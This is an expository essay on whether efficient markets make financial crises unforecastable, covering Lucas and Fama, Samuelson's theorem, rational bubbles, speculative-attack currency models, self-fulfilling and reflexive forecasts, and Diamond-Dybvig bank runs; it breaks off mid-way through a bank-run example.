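# Efficient markets and the claim that financial crises cannot be forecast

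## What did Lucas and Fama claim?

The efficient-market hypothesis is the claim that the prices of financial assets reflect the information available to traders, so nobody can use this information to earn abnormal returns. Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, gave it its standard form in 1970, and much of academic finance has worked from it since. The hypothesis implies that financial crises are hard to forecast, because if traders could foresee a fall in prices, they should already have sold and prices should already have fallen. Economists have disagreed since 2008 over how far that reasoning goes. Some have also argued that if prices reflect what traders know, an outsider should be able to infer traders' expectations from prices, including their expectations about transformative AI. Transformative AI means AI that would change economic growth or human survival on the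 scale of the Industrial Revolution.

The dispute about forecasting became serious after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Asset prices fell steeply, and many people asked why economists had not seen it coming. The British economist John Kay recalls that Queen Elizabeth II was one of them. In July 2009 The Economist (2009) ran a long attack on the state of economics, saying that few bubbles had burst more spectacularly than the discipline's reputation. Robert Lucas, a macroeconomist and Fama's colleague at Chicago, replied in the same magazine on 6 August.

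### Some terms

A crash is a large and fast fall in the price of a financial asset or market. A financial crisis is an episode in which the banking system loses much of its ability to lend, with or without a crash on the day it begins. A recession is a broad fall in output and employment that lasts for months. People often use the three words for one event because all three happened together in 2008, but they can happen separately. In October 1987 American share prices closed on a Monday more than 25% below their level on the previous Thursday. In a conversation that Chicago Booth Review filmed in 2016, Fama said there had been talk of a coming recession but it never arrived. In 2008 the recession began before Lehman failed, and house-building had already been dragging the American economy down for some time.

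The distinction matters because the efficient-market argument is about prices. A public forecast of a recession can be correct even if traders have already taken full account of it.

The return on an asset is its percentage gain in value over a period, counting any income it pays. A share that costs 100, pays a dividend of 2 and sells for 103 a year later has returned 5%. Investors will not usually hold a risky asset unless they expect it to earn more on average than a safe one, and this extra return is the risk premium. For American shares, it has historically been about five percentage points a year over short-term government bills, according to *What can you learn from Mr. Efficient Markets now* (Tully, 2013), a profile of Fama in Fortune magazine. An abnormal return is whatever an investor earns beyond fair compensation for waiting and bearing risk. Fama explains in *My Life in Finance*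 that the hypothesis concerns only abnormal returns, which should average zero given past information. A market can therefore be efficient even when shares are expected to rise, as they usually are.

Arbitrage is trading to profit from a mispricing. Fama's colleague Richard Thaler, a behavioural economist, gave him the example of a person who likes $20 bills so much that he would pay $100 for four of them. Anyone could make $20 on each trade until this person ran out of money or changed his mind. Real arbitrage is seldom so safe, but the same process is supposed to keep prices efficient. According to Chicago Booth's *Eugene Fama, Efficient Markets, and the Nobel Prize*, a trader who sees a sign of high future value that is not yet in the price buys, other traders do the same, and their buying raises the price until the advantage is gone.

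How much information do prices contain, though? Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, sorted the tests into three forms:

- Weak form: the information is past prices alone. If markets are efficient in this sense, nobody can earn abnormal returns by studying charts of what a share has done before.
- Semi-strong form: the information is everything obviously public, such as earnings announcements, annual reports and stock splits.
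- Strong form: the information includes what only some people know. The tests ask whether any group, for instance the managers of mutual funds, has a monopoly on knowledge that matters for prices.

Fama concluded in 1970 that there was no important evidence against the weak and semi-strong forms and only limited evidence against the strong form. He called the full hypothesis an "extreme null hypothesis" and said he did not expect it to be literally true. He grouped the tests by the information that prices were supposed to reflect, so that researchers could find the level at which the hypothesis failed.

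### Lucas's three claims

Lucas (2009), in *In defence of the dismal science*, says that economists will not have, "now or ever", a set of models that forecasts sudden falls in the value of financial assets like those that followed Lehman's failure. He considers this one of the main implications of Fama's hypothesis and adds that economists have known it for more than 40 years. He states the hypothesis in roughly its semi-strong form, that the price reflects all relevant and generally available information.

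Lucas argued that if an economist had a formula that could reliably forecast crises a week ahead, the formula would become generally available information and prices would fall a week earlier. For example, suppose the formula predicts on a Monday that shares now trading at 100 will drop to 80 the following Monday. Everyone who believes the forecast wants to sell at once, and none of them will pay 100 for something that will fetch 80 in a week. The price therefore drops to about 80 on the first Monday instead of the second.

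The argument is neat and assumes only that the formula is reliable, that traders know about it and believe it, and that they can sell. But Lucas applies it to more than it clearly supports. He begins with falls in asset prices, and by the time he reaches the formula he is writing about "crises". If traders learn that shares will drop next week, they can sell now, which makes the price drop immediately. If they learned that banks would stop lending next spring, they could sell bank shares today, which would bring forward the crash in those shares. It would not necessarily bring forward the banking trouble, and it wouldn't obviously prevent it.

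Lucas stresses that the efficient-market hypothesis is an empirical claim. Fama tested it on actual prices, the tests could have come out either way, and in Lucas's view they came out very favourably. But favourable tests can't show that nobody will ever be able to forecast a crisis. That claim has to rest on the argument about the formula, which covers only knowledge that has become public.

Lucas's second claim is that the known exceptions to market efficiency are too small to matter for macroeconomic analysis and forecasting. He grants that researchers have found "anomalies" over the years, and that even tiny ones are interesting to somebody who manages enough money, but he gives no sizes. He presumably means that traders cannot make much from them. In the filmed conversation, Thaler separates the question of whether anyone can beat the market from whether prices are right. He and Fama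 agree almost completely that investors should behave as if they can't beat the market. On whether prices are right, Thaler points to 1987. He doubts that the value of the world economy fell by a quarter over a few days in which, as he sees it, nothing happened. If he is right, prices can be a long way off without giving investors an easy way to profit, and a macroeconomist would care about that even if a fund manager did not. The tests that Lucas praises mostly bear on whether investors can profit, so they support his second claim less than he suggests.

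The third claim concerns policy, and Lucas calls it the main lesson of the hypothesis for policymakers. He thinks it is futile for governments to fight crises or recessions by looking for officials who can spot a bubble and burst it. "If these people exist," he jokes, "we will not be able to afford them." Someone who could reliably tell when a market was about to collapse would earn far more by trading on it than from any public salary. The joke is in slight tension with "now or ever", since it allows that such people might exist. The two are consistent if their skill is private, because the semi-strong form puts no limit on what a secretive individual may know. But the third claim is then as much about pay and recruitment as about what anybody can know.

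The Economist had also criticized the profession for one set of forecasts. In the summer of 2007 Frederic Mishkin, then a governor of the Federal Reserve, presented simulations from the Fed's main forecasting model, FRB/US, in which the fall in house-building did only moderate damage. Critics saw this as a failure to predict the crisis of September 2008. Lucas answers that the simulations were forecasts of what to expect if no crisis occurred, and that Mishkin never offered them as an assurance that none would. Until Lehman failed, he says, the recession was a fairly typical modest post-war downturn, much as Mishkin's figures implied. After the failure, very similar models updated with the new information gave what he calls very accurate estimates of how far private spending would fall over the next two quarters.

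This is a fair defence of the model, but less obviously one of the forecasters, because the condition "if there is no crisis" left out the thing people most wanted to know about. Lucas says that Mishkin "recognised the potential for a financial crisis in 2007, of course", and that Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chairman, did too. But he denies that they should have acted on it with anything like the measures they used later. He compares that to turning abruptly off the road because an oncoming car might swerve into your lane. In his view, the only realistic course was to keep your eyes open and hope for the best.

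So Lucas in effect accepts that somebody could have known in 2007 that a crisis was possible without knowing that it would come in September 2008. He doesn't say how probable it was, but the comparison with the road depends on the probability being low, since a driver who saw the other car weaving might well pull over. Kay's summary of the article, that economic theory predicts that such events cannot be predicted, captures the first claim well but omits this concession.

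### Fama's missing evidence

Lucas appeals to Fama's authority, but Fama himself argues differently. He makes his most formal statement in his Nobel lecture, *Two Pillars of Asset Pricing* (Fama 2013), where he defines a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You 2019) later built a set of tests around this definition. In a passage reproduced in Alpha Architect's *Are Stock Market Bubbles Identifiable*, Fama says that the available research contains "no reliable evidence that stock market price declines are ever predictable". He concludes that confident talk about bubbles, "at least as the literature now stands", expresses belief rather than evidence.

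This definition is demanding. Most people would call an asset a bubble if its price had risen far above any sensible valuation, and Thaler defines the word this way. His favourite case is a fund with the ticker symbol CUBA, which owned nothing in Cuba and for years traded at 10 to 15% less than the value of its holdings. When President Obama announced that he would relax relations with Cuba, the price jumped to 70% more than the holdings were worth, although the holdings had not changed. Fama didn't dispute the facts, but he called the case an anecdote. He said he wanted a systematic way of identifying bubbles, which for him means being able to predict that the rise will end. He added that people had tried this and their tests had failed.

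Fama distrusts anything short of a systematic test because, as he told WNIN's *What's a Bubble* (2013), after every crash the media find and celebrate somebody who predicted it, but nobody checks that person's earlier predictions to see whether he was just lucky. With enough forecasters making enough forecasts, some will be right about any given crash. Warnings can also come very early. Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, spoke of "irrational exuberance" in late 1996. Chief Investment Officer's *You Can’t Spot a Bubble, So Don’t Even Try, Says Eugene Fama* notes that an investor who sold everything on hearing him would have missed more than three years of large gains.

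Fama's argument about the crashes of 1929 and 1987 is weaker. In a 2007 interview excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Interview with Eugene Fama* (2007), he observed that the 1929 crash turned out to be too small, because the market kept falling afterwards, and the 1987 crash too big, because the market recovered. He would expect one underreaction and one overreaction from an efficient market. But two coin flips also produce one head and one tail half the time, so two crashes are weak evidence either way.

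Fama thinks share prices fell in 2008 because the risk premium rose, not because a bubble burst. In Tully's profile he asks the reader to imagine that investors in 2008 saw a 10% chance of a depression. Shares were riskier then, which would partly justify a lower price, and people who had just lost a lot of money were also less willing to bear risk. Buyers who demand a higher future return will pay less today, so prices can fall a long way before profits or dividends have changed much. Fama and his frequent co-author Kenneth French had argued in the late 1980s that swings in the risk premium explain most of the market's movements.

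This account implies that investors can partly predict returns, because average future returns vary with the risk premium, which is high in bad times and low in good ones. Fama accepts this. "Market efficiency does not imply that the risk premium is constant," he says in CFA Institute's *Eugene Fama Defends Investor Rationality and Market Efficiency* (2012). When Tully asked him about a dividend yield that had fallen to 2%, he answered that shares would most likely return less than their historical five percentage points over bills. He was forecasting the stock market from public information, but he predicted a low premium over many years, not a sharp decline.

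Fama also concedes that the hypothesis fails in some cases, such as when prices take a few days too long to adjust fully to earnings announcements. Momentum, the tendency of shares that have recently done well to keep doing well for some months, gives him "the biggest problems of all", because he cannot build a measure of risk that changes fast enough to explain it. He told Thaler that efficiency is a model and that the question is how inefficient markets are.

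Lucas's claim is therefore much stronger than Fama's. Lucas holds that a public and reliable forecast of a sudden fall cannot exist, because traders would destroy it by using it. Fama holds that nobody has yet shown such falls to be predictable, and his qualification "as the literature now stands" allows that somebody might. Greenwood and colleagues have since claimed to do so in part. They find that a crash is much more likely after a steep rise in an industry's share prices, although returns are not low on average. To be consistent, Fama must judge whether the statistics behind such a result hold up. Lucas could accept the statistics for the past and still say that the pattern will vanish once traders have read the paper. Fama told WNIN that he would be convinced if Shiller could predict, say, the next ten bubbles. By Lucas's reasoning, Shiller could not do this in public, because well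 before the tenth prediction traders would be selling as soon as he spoke.

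## What does market efficiency rule out, and what does it leave open?

Lucas's argument about the formula is an informal version of a theorem that the American economist Paul Samuelson published in 1965. In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (Samuelson 2015, a reprint), he starts from a general model of price changes and deduces that the expected gain is zero and the next change is uncorrelated with earlier ones. He then replaces zero with a constant average percentage gain, which suits assets that people hold for a return.

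The theorem is easiest to follow for a futures contract, an agreement to buy something on a later date at a price that the two sides settle now. Take wheat for delivery in September, and suppose that each week the contract trades at the best available estimate of what wheat will cost in September. Next week traders will know more and may have a different estimate, but they can't already know which way it will differ. A trader who expects to raise her estimate next week should raise it now. Let Fₜ be the contract price in week t and S the September price of wheat. Eₜ[x] stands for the average of the possible values of x, each weighted by its probability given what traders know in week t. Then

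Fₜ = Eₜ[S], and so Eₜ[Fₜ₊₁] = Eₜ[Eₜ₊₁[S]] = Eₜ[S] = Fₜ.

The contract price will probably change next week, but the expected change is zero. The price of wheat itself can still be predictable. It may fall after every harvest, and the contract price will already allow for that.

The VIX is a similar example from finance. It is an index of how much traders expect American shares to move over the next month, and it is partly predictable because it tends to fall back towards normal after a spike. Nobody can buy the index itself, but people trade futures on it. Aragon, Mehra and Wahal (2018), in *Do Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly?*, found that the futures prices already reflect the predictable part of volatility and are themselves unpredictable. Nobody can buy the unemployment rate or the volume of bank lending either, so the theorem doesn't rule out forecasting them.

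For a share, the calculation has to include dividends and the return that holders require:

Pₜ = Eₜ[Pₜ₊₁ + Dₜ₊₁] / (1 + r)

Today's price equals the expected value of the next period's price plus any dividend, discounted at a rate that covers interest and the risk premium. In Lucas's case, everyone knows that a share now trading at 100 will be worth 70 next week. Today's price should then be below 70 by only a week's interest, which is about 0.1% at 5% a year, so the share should drop to 69.93 at once.

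### A crash that may or may not come

Forecasters seldom claim certainty, though. Suppose instead that everyone learns of a 10% chance that the share will fall to 70 next week. The shares of a drug company that is waiting for a regulator's decision might be in this position. If we ignore interest and the risk premium, the share can stay at 100 today as long as it will rise to x when no crash comes, where

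0.9x + 0.1 × 70 = 100.

This gives x = 103.33. Somebody who bets against the share, by borrowing it, selling it at 100 and buying it back a week later, gains 30 if the crash comes and loses 3.33 if it doesn't. The expected profit is 0.1 × 30 − 0.9 × 3.33, which is zero. So nobody can make money on average by trading on the probability of a crash, even though that probability is public and correct.

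The price may still move when traders first hear of the danger. If the share will be worth only 100 without a crash, its price drops to 97 on the news, after which buying it is again a fair bet. The table gives both calculations for other probabilities.

| Chance of a fall to 70 next week | Price next week without a crash, for the share to stay at 100 today | Price today, if the share will be worth 100 without a crash |
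|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100.3 | 99.7 |
| 10% | 103.3 | 97 |
| 50% | 130 | 85 |
| 90% | 370 | 73 |

In the bottom row, the price can stay at 100 only if the share has some chance of nearly quadrupling within a week. Few shares do, so when traders are 90% sure of a crash, most of the fall happens immediately. Lucas's conclusion therefore depends heavily on the word "reliably". It is about right when the forecast chance of a crash is close to 100%, but it fails when the chance is 10%, even though a 10% chance of losing 30% in a week is alarming.

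Forecasts of this kind are hard to judge afterwards. Suppose the share faces the same 10% risk of losing 30% every week. To offset that risk, it must rise by 3.3% in each quiet week. There is a 35% chance of ten quiet weeks in a row, which would leave the share about 39% higher. An economist who had correctly warned of the 10% risk in each of those weeks would seem to have been wrong. If the crash came in the eleventh week, she would seem to have predicted it, and Fama would fairly ask about the ten earlier warnings. Testing whether 10% was the right figure would take many such forecasts, about many shares.

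The same arithmetic works when the share is simply overpriced. In 1982 the economists Olivier Blanchard and Mark Watson described a "rational bubble", in which people knowingly pay more for an asset than its future dividends are worth because they expect to sell it on. Split the price of 100 into 70 for the dividends and 30 for the bubble. People will hold the bubble part only if they expect it to earn the required return r like anything else. If it survives each period with probability π and otherwise vanishes, its growth rate while it survives has to be

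(1 + r)/π − 1.

With π at 0.9 and no interest, the bubble grows by 11.1%, from 30 to 33.3, and the share price goes to 103.3 as before. With a required return of 5% over a year, the bubble has to grow by 16.7% if its chance of surviving the year is 0.9, and by 50% if that chance is 0.7. The extra growth compensates holders for the risk of collapse.

*Modern Approaches to Asset Price Formation*, a 1995 Reserve Bank of Australia survey, notes that Blanchard and Watson let a bubble's chance of survival depend on how long it has lasted, how far the price has moved from its fundamental value, or news about the economy. A bubble that became more fragile with age would have to grow ever faster to keep its holders. The survey adds that rational investors can be certain that such a bubble will eventually collapse. If its chance of surviving each year is 0.9, its chance of lasting fifty years is about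 half of one percent. Everybody in this market could publicly agree that the bubble will burst. But the average return in every period is normal, so nobody could profit from saying so, and it isn't a bubble by Fama's definition.

There are good reasons to doubt that rational bubbles exist. A bubble's expected value has to grow at the rate r forever, so it is eventually expected to dwarf the dividends. An asset with a known final value can't have a bubble. If a bond will repay 100 on a fixed date, nobody will pay more than 100 on the last day, so nobody will pay a bubble price the day before, and so on back to the present. Tirole (1982), in *On the Possibility of Speculation under Rational Expectations*, goes further and argues that price bubbles depend on the myopia of traders. In his analysis, speculation relies on inconsistent plans unless traders start from different beliefs or use the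 market as insurance. Roughly, each trader plans to get out by selling to another. But the point about crash probabilities doesn't depend on bubbles, because the drug company's shares behave in the same way and their price may be exactly right.

### Predictable returns

These examples ignored the risk premium. Lucas himself developed one of the standard models of it in *Asset Prices in an Exchange Economy* (1978). In the model, consumers are identical, productivity varies at random, and each asset is a claim on part of the output of a productive unit. Asset prices vary along with productivity. Since an extra unit of output is worth more to people in a lean year than in a good one, they will pay less for an asset that pays out mostly in good years, and the size of that discount can change over time.

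Such changes can move prices a long way. Suppose investors expect a share to pay a dividend of 5 every year for ever. If they require a return of 5%, the share is worth 5/0.05, or 100. If they become more nervous and require 7%, it is worth 5/0.07, or about 71. The price falls by 29% although expected dividends have not changed. From then on the share will return 7% a year on average, and anyone can predict this from the dividend yield, which has risen from 5% to 7%. No one earns an abnormal return, because investors now demand 7% for bearing the risk. Fama explains 2008 in this way.

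It's hard for a researcher to tell a risk premium, the extra return investors require for bearing risk, from a mistake by the market. Fama pointed out in 1970 that the statement that prices "fully reflect" information has no testable implications on its own. Testing it requires a model of the return investors should expect. Suppose the model predicts 5% and the shares return 7%. The extra two percentage points may be an abnormal return, in which case the market was inefficient, or the model may have understated the risk premium. Economists call this the joint-hypothesis problem, because any test of market efficiency also tests an assumed model of the risk premium, and a failed test could mean that either is wrong.

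Critics complain that defenders of efficiency can use risk premiums to explain away almost anything, and they are partly right. But some patterns, such as a predictable fall of 30% next week, are far too large for any sensible risk premium to explain. A premium of five percentage points a year comes to about 0.1% a week. Even if panicking investors demanded fifty points a year, that would be only about 1% a week.

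The sign of the predicted return matters too. Shares tend to do badly when people are already losing money elsewhere, so investors should want a positive premium for holding them. If public information showed that the stock market would return less on average than safe government bills, that would be strong evidence against efficiency. A few assets can have a negative premium because they pay out in bad times, as insurance does, but the stock market as a whole isn't one of them. Fama therefore has a good reason to insist on a predictable decline, though the test is demanding. Greenwood and colleagues' finding about industry crashes doesn't meet it, because average returns were not low, and the finding is compatible with efficient prices.

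Market efficiency leaves much more room for predictable returns over long horizons. If the premium on shares over bills can vary between two and eight points a year, then shares might return anywhere from 22% to 116% more than bills over ten years, assuming the premium stays at its starting level. Fama's own forecast, based on a low dividend yield, could therefore be right even if shares were correctly priced.

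### A crisis with a known date

In one family of currency crisis models, everybody can know the date of a crisis years ahead and still not profit from it. *Currency Crises* (Krugman, Rogoff and colleagues, 1999) traces the idea to work on commodities by Stephen Salant, who was at the Federal Reserve in the mid-1970s. Salant asked what would happen if an official agency promised to buy and sell a commodity at a fixed price. As long as the price would have been lower without the agency, speculators would sell to it and it would build up a large stockpile. But once the price would have been higher without the agency, they would buy the whole stockpile almost instantly.

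Krugman (1979), in *A Model of Balance-of-Payments Crises*, applied similar reasoning to a central bank that keeps its exchange rate fixed by selling foreign currency from its reserves. The reserves decline gradually until speculators suddenly buy all that remain, generally well before they would otherwise have run out, and the bank has to let the currency float.

In 1984, Robert Flood and Peter Garber simplified the model so that one can calculate the date of the attack. *Economic Models of Speculative Attacks and the Drachma Crisis of May 1994* (Flood and Kramer, 1996) gives the derivation. The government runs a deficit, and the central bank pays for it by creating domestic credit D, which grows by μ a year. The money supply is D plus the reserves R. The exchange rate s is the price of foreign currency in domestic money, so a higher s means a weaker domestic currency. Domestic prices move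 in proportion to s. The domestic interest rate equals the foreign rate plus the expected rate of depreciation, and people hold less money when interest rates are higher.

While the exchange rate is fixed, people want to hold a constant amount of money, so every unit of new credit costs the bank a unit of reserves. After an attack there are no reserves left and the money supply is just D. For people to be willing to hold it, the floating exchange rate has to satisfy

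D = βs − α(ds/dt),

where β measures how much money people hold when the currency is stable, and α how sharply they cut back when it is losing value. The solution is

s = αμ/β² + D/β.

This is the "shadow" exchange rate, the one that would prevail if speculators took all the reserves today. It rises steadily as D grows, and the attack comes when it reaches the fixed rate. If the bank starts with reserves of R₀, the date is

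t* = (R₀ − αμ/β)/μ.

In an invented example, the fixed rate is 1, β is 100 and α is 200. The bank starts with reserves of 40 billion and domestic credit of 60 billion, which grows by 5 billion a year. Without an attack, the reserves would last eight years. But the attack happens once reserves fall to αμ/β, which is 10 billion here, so it comes after six years.

The attack comes after six years, when the shadow rate is exactly 1.00. After four years the shadow rate is 0.90, so speculators who attacked then would pay 1.00 for foreign currency that would be worth 0.90 as soon as the reserves were gone. If they all waited the full eight years, the shadow rate would be 1.10, and anyone who bought just before the end would make an instant 10% profit. Each speculator would therefore try to buy slightly before the others, which moves the attack earlier until the instant profit disappears at six years.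 On the day of the attack, the exchange rate doesn't jump, but the domestic short-term interest rate jumps by five percentage points, as everyone knew it would. The currency then begins to lose value at about 5% a year.

Krugman (1996), in *Are Currency Crises Self-Fulfilling?*, summarizes the standard result by saying that a crisis occurs "as soon as a speculative attack can succeed". Traders reason backward from the eventual collapse, just as Lucas's traders do when they hear about next week's crash. Lucas's traders bring the crash forward until the forecast is useless, but here the process stops at a definite date because attacking any earlier would lose money. Anyone could publish the formula for t* on the first day and it would still be correct six years later, though whether published forecasts can generally survive the reactions to them is a larger question. This model has no sudden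 fall in prices for the formula to bring forward, so Lucas's argument that a forecast makes prices fall earlier does not apply. On the forecast day the central bank loses its last 10 billion and its fixed exchange rate, which is surely a crisis in the ordinary sense of the word.

The model assumes that governments and central banks act mechanically, but real currencies often jump. Thailand gave up its fixed rate for the baht on 2 July 1997, and the currency quickly lost more than 20%. If speculators had all known the date, they would have sold earlier, so at least some of them must have been unsure of it. The earlier example applies when the date is uncertain. If a currency has a 10% chance each month of losing 20%, people will want about 2% a month in extra interest to hold it. High interest rates can then be a public warning of a devaluation without giving anybody an easy profit.

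A speculative attack on the Greek drachma failed in May 1994. According to Flood and Kramer, Greek public debt had reached about 120% of GDP, the drachma looked overvalued, and foreign-exchange dealers were openly predicting a crisis. In the week of 9–13 May, the Bank of Greece spent about $1 billion, a quarter of its liquid reserves, to defend the currency. It also raised its overnight penalty rate to 185% a year, or about half a percent a day, which made it very expensive to borrow drachmas and bet against them. By mid-June the drachma had more than recovered its losses against the dollar. The dealers were right that the currency was in danger, but a government willing to tolerate such high interest rates can change the outcome. The formula for t* does not account for this.

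Later models make the government's choice explicit, and in some of them even a sound currency can collapse. Maurice Obstfeld argued in *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* that a permanently viable fixed rate may break down because people expect it to. In Krugman's simple version, the government would prefer a weaker currency, say to reduce unemployment, but would suffer a fixed loss of reputation, C, if it devalued. Let g be the gap between the official rate and the rate the government would prefer, and let a and b measure how much the gap itself and the fear of devaluation hurt. If traders expect no devaluation, the government devalues only when (ag)² is greater than C. If they do expect one, interest rates rise and defending the official rate becomes more painful, so the government devalues when ((a + b)g)² is greater than C.

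Suppose a and b are both 1, C is 100 and we measure the gap in percent. If the gap is below 5%, the currency is safe whatever traders think. If it is above 10%, the government will devalue anyway. In between, the currency collapses if traders expect it to and survives otherwise. An economist who finds a gap of 7% can correctly say that the country is vulnerable, but she can't say when the currency will collapse, because it may never do so. Krugman thinks people have made too much of this middle range. If everyone knows that the gap will keep growing, traders can again reason backward from the eventual collapse, and the range in which the timing is arbitrary shrinks or disappears.

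Economists still use these models to explain actual crises. *I Don't Want Your Dollars* (Goldstein and Neumeyer, 2026) interprets the end of Bretton Woods, the post-war system of fixed exchange rates, as a sequence of attacks on the dollar between 1971 and 1973. It argues that faster growth in American domestic credit from the 1960s, together with more integrated capital markets, had made the dollar's fixed rates unsustainable. Economists can make this kind of diagnosis even if nobody knew which week the system would end.

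### Forecasts that are compatible with efficient prices

Market efficiency therefore rules out a fairly narrow kind of forecast, a reliable public prediction that the price of a freely traded asset will fall sharply by a particular date in the near future. It also makes it very hard to accept any public rule that predicts ordinary shares will return less than Treasury bills. Lucas is right that no economist will have a lasting formula for such predictions if traders can and do act on it.

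A forecast that gives only a probability can be consistent with an efficient market. Suppose an economist says there is a 40% chance that share prices will fall by 40% within two years. If we again ignore interest and the risk premium, investors can believe her and still hold their shares at today's price as long as they expect a gain of about 27% if the crash doesn't come, which may seem plausible in a boom. If the chance were 90%, they would need to expect a gain of 360%, so they would sell instead. It is therefore useful to ask anyone who publicly predicts a crash what they think shareholders will earn if it doesn't happen. If the answer is "not much", the forecaster must think that prices are too high today, and should explain why other traders haven't noticed.

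Bank failures are easier to reconcile with efficiency. Suppose a troubled bank's shares will be worth 40 if it survives the year and nothing if it fails, and everyone puts the chance of failure at 90%. The shares trade at 4. Everyone correctly expects that the bank will very probably fail, but buying or selling at 4 makes no money on average. Most of the fall in the share price has already happened, but the bank hasn't yet failed, and its borrowers haven't yet lost their source of credit. Similarly, people may lose their jobs in a recession months after share prices have adjusted to the news.

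Samuelson's theorem covers only prices, which limits what Lucas can claim about 2008. Suppose an economist had said in the summer of 2007 that there was a 30% chance of several large American banks failing within two years. She could have been right even if every share price that day was also right. The theorem can't be used to judge whether the evidence available in 2007 would have justified her estimate. That would require studying credit, house prices and past crises.

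## Must a published forecast of a crisis defeat itself?

Lucas's traders sell because they have read a forecast about their own market. Economists had worried about such reactions long before 2009. Oskar Morgenstern, who later founded game theory with John von Neumann, wrote a book in 1928 on whether economic forecasting was possible at all. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) summarize his reasoning in *Performative Prediction*, a forecast with enough authority and reach changes what people do, and so changes the outcome it was supposed to predict. Morgenstern concluded that economists could not forecast the economy with theory and statistics alone.

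He illustrated the problem with a story in which Sherlock Holmes is fleeing from Professor Moriarty on the train to Dover. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, he should get off earlier. But Moriarty can foresee that, so perhaps Holmes should stay on, and so on without end. If a newspaper announced where Holmes would get off, he would get off somewhere else.

A forecast is self-defeating if publishing it leads people to act in ways that make it false. The newspaper's forecast is clearly self-defeating. Morgenstern's conclusion holds only if economic forecasts in general are too.

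### Allowing for the reaction

Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied to this argument in 1954, and so did Herbert Simon in a separate paper. Grunberg and Modigliani wrote about prices, and Simon about election polls, which may draw voters towards the leader or towards the underdog. Their answer was that a forecaster can allow for her readers' reaction before she publishes. Let F be the published forecast and R(F) the outcome that follows once people have read it. She needs a forecast F* for which

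F* = R(F*).

Suppose F and R(F) both lie between 0 and 1, and R is continuous, so a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. If she publishes 0, the outcome can't be lower than the forecast, and if she publishes 1, it can't be higher. As F goes from 0 to 1, the gap R(F) − F therefore starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since the gap can't jump, it must equal zero at some forecast F*.

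For example, suppose the chance of a banking crisis next year is 0.40 if nobody publishes anything. Warnings make banks more careful, so

R(F) = 0.40 − 0.25F.

Suppose the chance of a crisis is 0.40 if no forecast is published, and a published forecast F lowers it by 0.25F because banks become more careful. If an economist publishes 0.40, the chance drops to 0.30 and her forecast is too high. A forecast that stays correct after publication must satisfy F = 0.40 − 0.25F, which gives F = 0.40/1.25 = 0.32. Banks that read this forecast become just careful enough to lower the chance from 0.40 to 0.32.

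Philosophers call such forecasts reflexive predictions. Roger Buck wrote about them in 1963, and in 1973 George Romanos defined them as predictions whose wording or publication helps cause them to come out true or false. Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, argues that this definition is too narrow because it covers only predictions whose publication is enough to settle whether the event happens. Kopec calls a prediction strongly reflexive if publishing it is enough to switch it from true to false or the reverse. His wider class of weakly reflexive predictions requires only that publication change the probability of the event. The bank warning is only weakly reflexive, but Morgenstern's argument requires a strongly reflexive prediction. Kopec left open how to treat forecasts that are themselves probabilities, but the condition F* = R(F*) works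 for them unchanged. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) applies the condition to probabilities and also models a prediction market in which prices settle close to a self-consistent forecast as long as each trader is small.

The theorem guarantees that F* exists, but the economist still has to find it. To do that she has to know R, including how far people will believe her, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. If banks react only half as strongly as she assumes, F* is about 0.36 rather than 0.32.

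She might find a forecast that stays correct once published by trial and error. After publishing 0.40 and observing 0.30, she could publish 0.30 and observe 0.325, then publish 0.325 and observe 0.319. The error shrinks by a factor of four each time. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a similar result for machine-learning models that developers retrain on data the models have influenced. The retraining settles down if the data do not respond too strongly to the model. But trial and error needs plenty of data, and a country may go decades between banking crises, so nobody can observe how often crises follow a published 40%. Grunberg and Modigliani thought the main difficulty was making a correct private forecast, which seems too optimistic when R is so hard to measure.

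The theorem's continuity condition is also a real restriction. The sociologist Richard Henshel doubted that people's reactions are smooth enough for the theorem to apply often, according to *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023). Suppose a regulator forces banks to raise capital whenever the published chance of a crisis reaches 30%, which cuts the chance from 40% to 10%. No published forecast can then be correct. Any forecast below 30% is too low, because the regulator does nothing and the chance stays at 40%. Any forecast of 30% or more is too high, because the chance falls to 10%.

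Perdomo (2025) shows in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that randomizing the forecast avoids this problem. In the example, the economist could publish 29.9% two times out of three and 30% otherwise. The regulator would act a third of the time, crises would occur in about 30% of cases, and a reader who rounds to whole numbers would find the forecasts correct on average. But that reader would learn almost nothing, because the forecast would always look like 30% while the true chance was either 40% or 10%, depending on whether the regulator acted. Perdomo proves that, in general, forecasts can match outcomes on average and yet explain none of the variation in them.

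If the economist instead published 30% every time, she would be wrong every time, but crises would occur in only 10% of cases. Most people would prefer that. The warning is meant to prevent the crisis it predicts, so accuracy is a strange way to judge it.

Smooth reactions to a forecast do not guarantee that a correct forecast exists. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, unless the forecaster relies on a very narrow class of data. So Morgenstern was wrong to think that reactions defeat every forecast, but some quantities have no correct public forecast.

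### Warnings that cause the crisis

Depositors who hear a warning may make a crisis more likely, unlike the careful banks in the example. *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) gives the standard model of this. Banks promise depositors their money on demand but put it into loans that are worth much less if called in early. *Banks and Liquidity Creation* (Diamond, 2007) gives a numerical version.

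A hundred people each deposit $1. The bank invests the $100 in projects that return $2 per dollar if it waits until date 2, but only $1 if it stops them at date 1. Twenty-five depositors will turn out to need their money at date 1, and nobody knows in advance who they are. The bank offers $1.28 to anyone who withdraws at date 1 and divides what is left among those who wait. If only the 25 withdraw, the bank liquidates $32 of its projects. The other $68 grows to $136, and each of the remaining 75 depositors gets $1.81. If a fraction f withdraws early, those who wait get

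2(1 − 1.28f)/(1 − f).

| Depositors who withdraw at date 1 | Payment at date 2 to each who waits |
|---|---|
| 25 | $1.81 |
| 50 | $1.44 |
| 70 | $0.69 |
| 79 or more | nothing |

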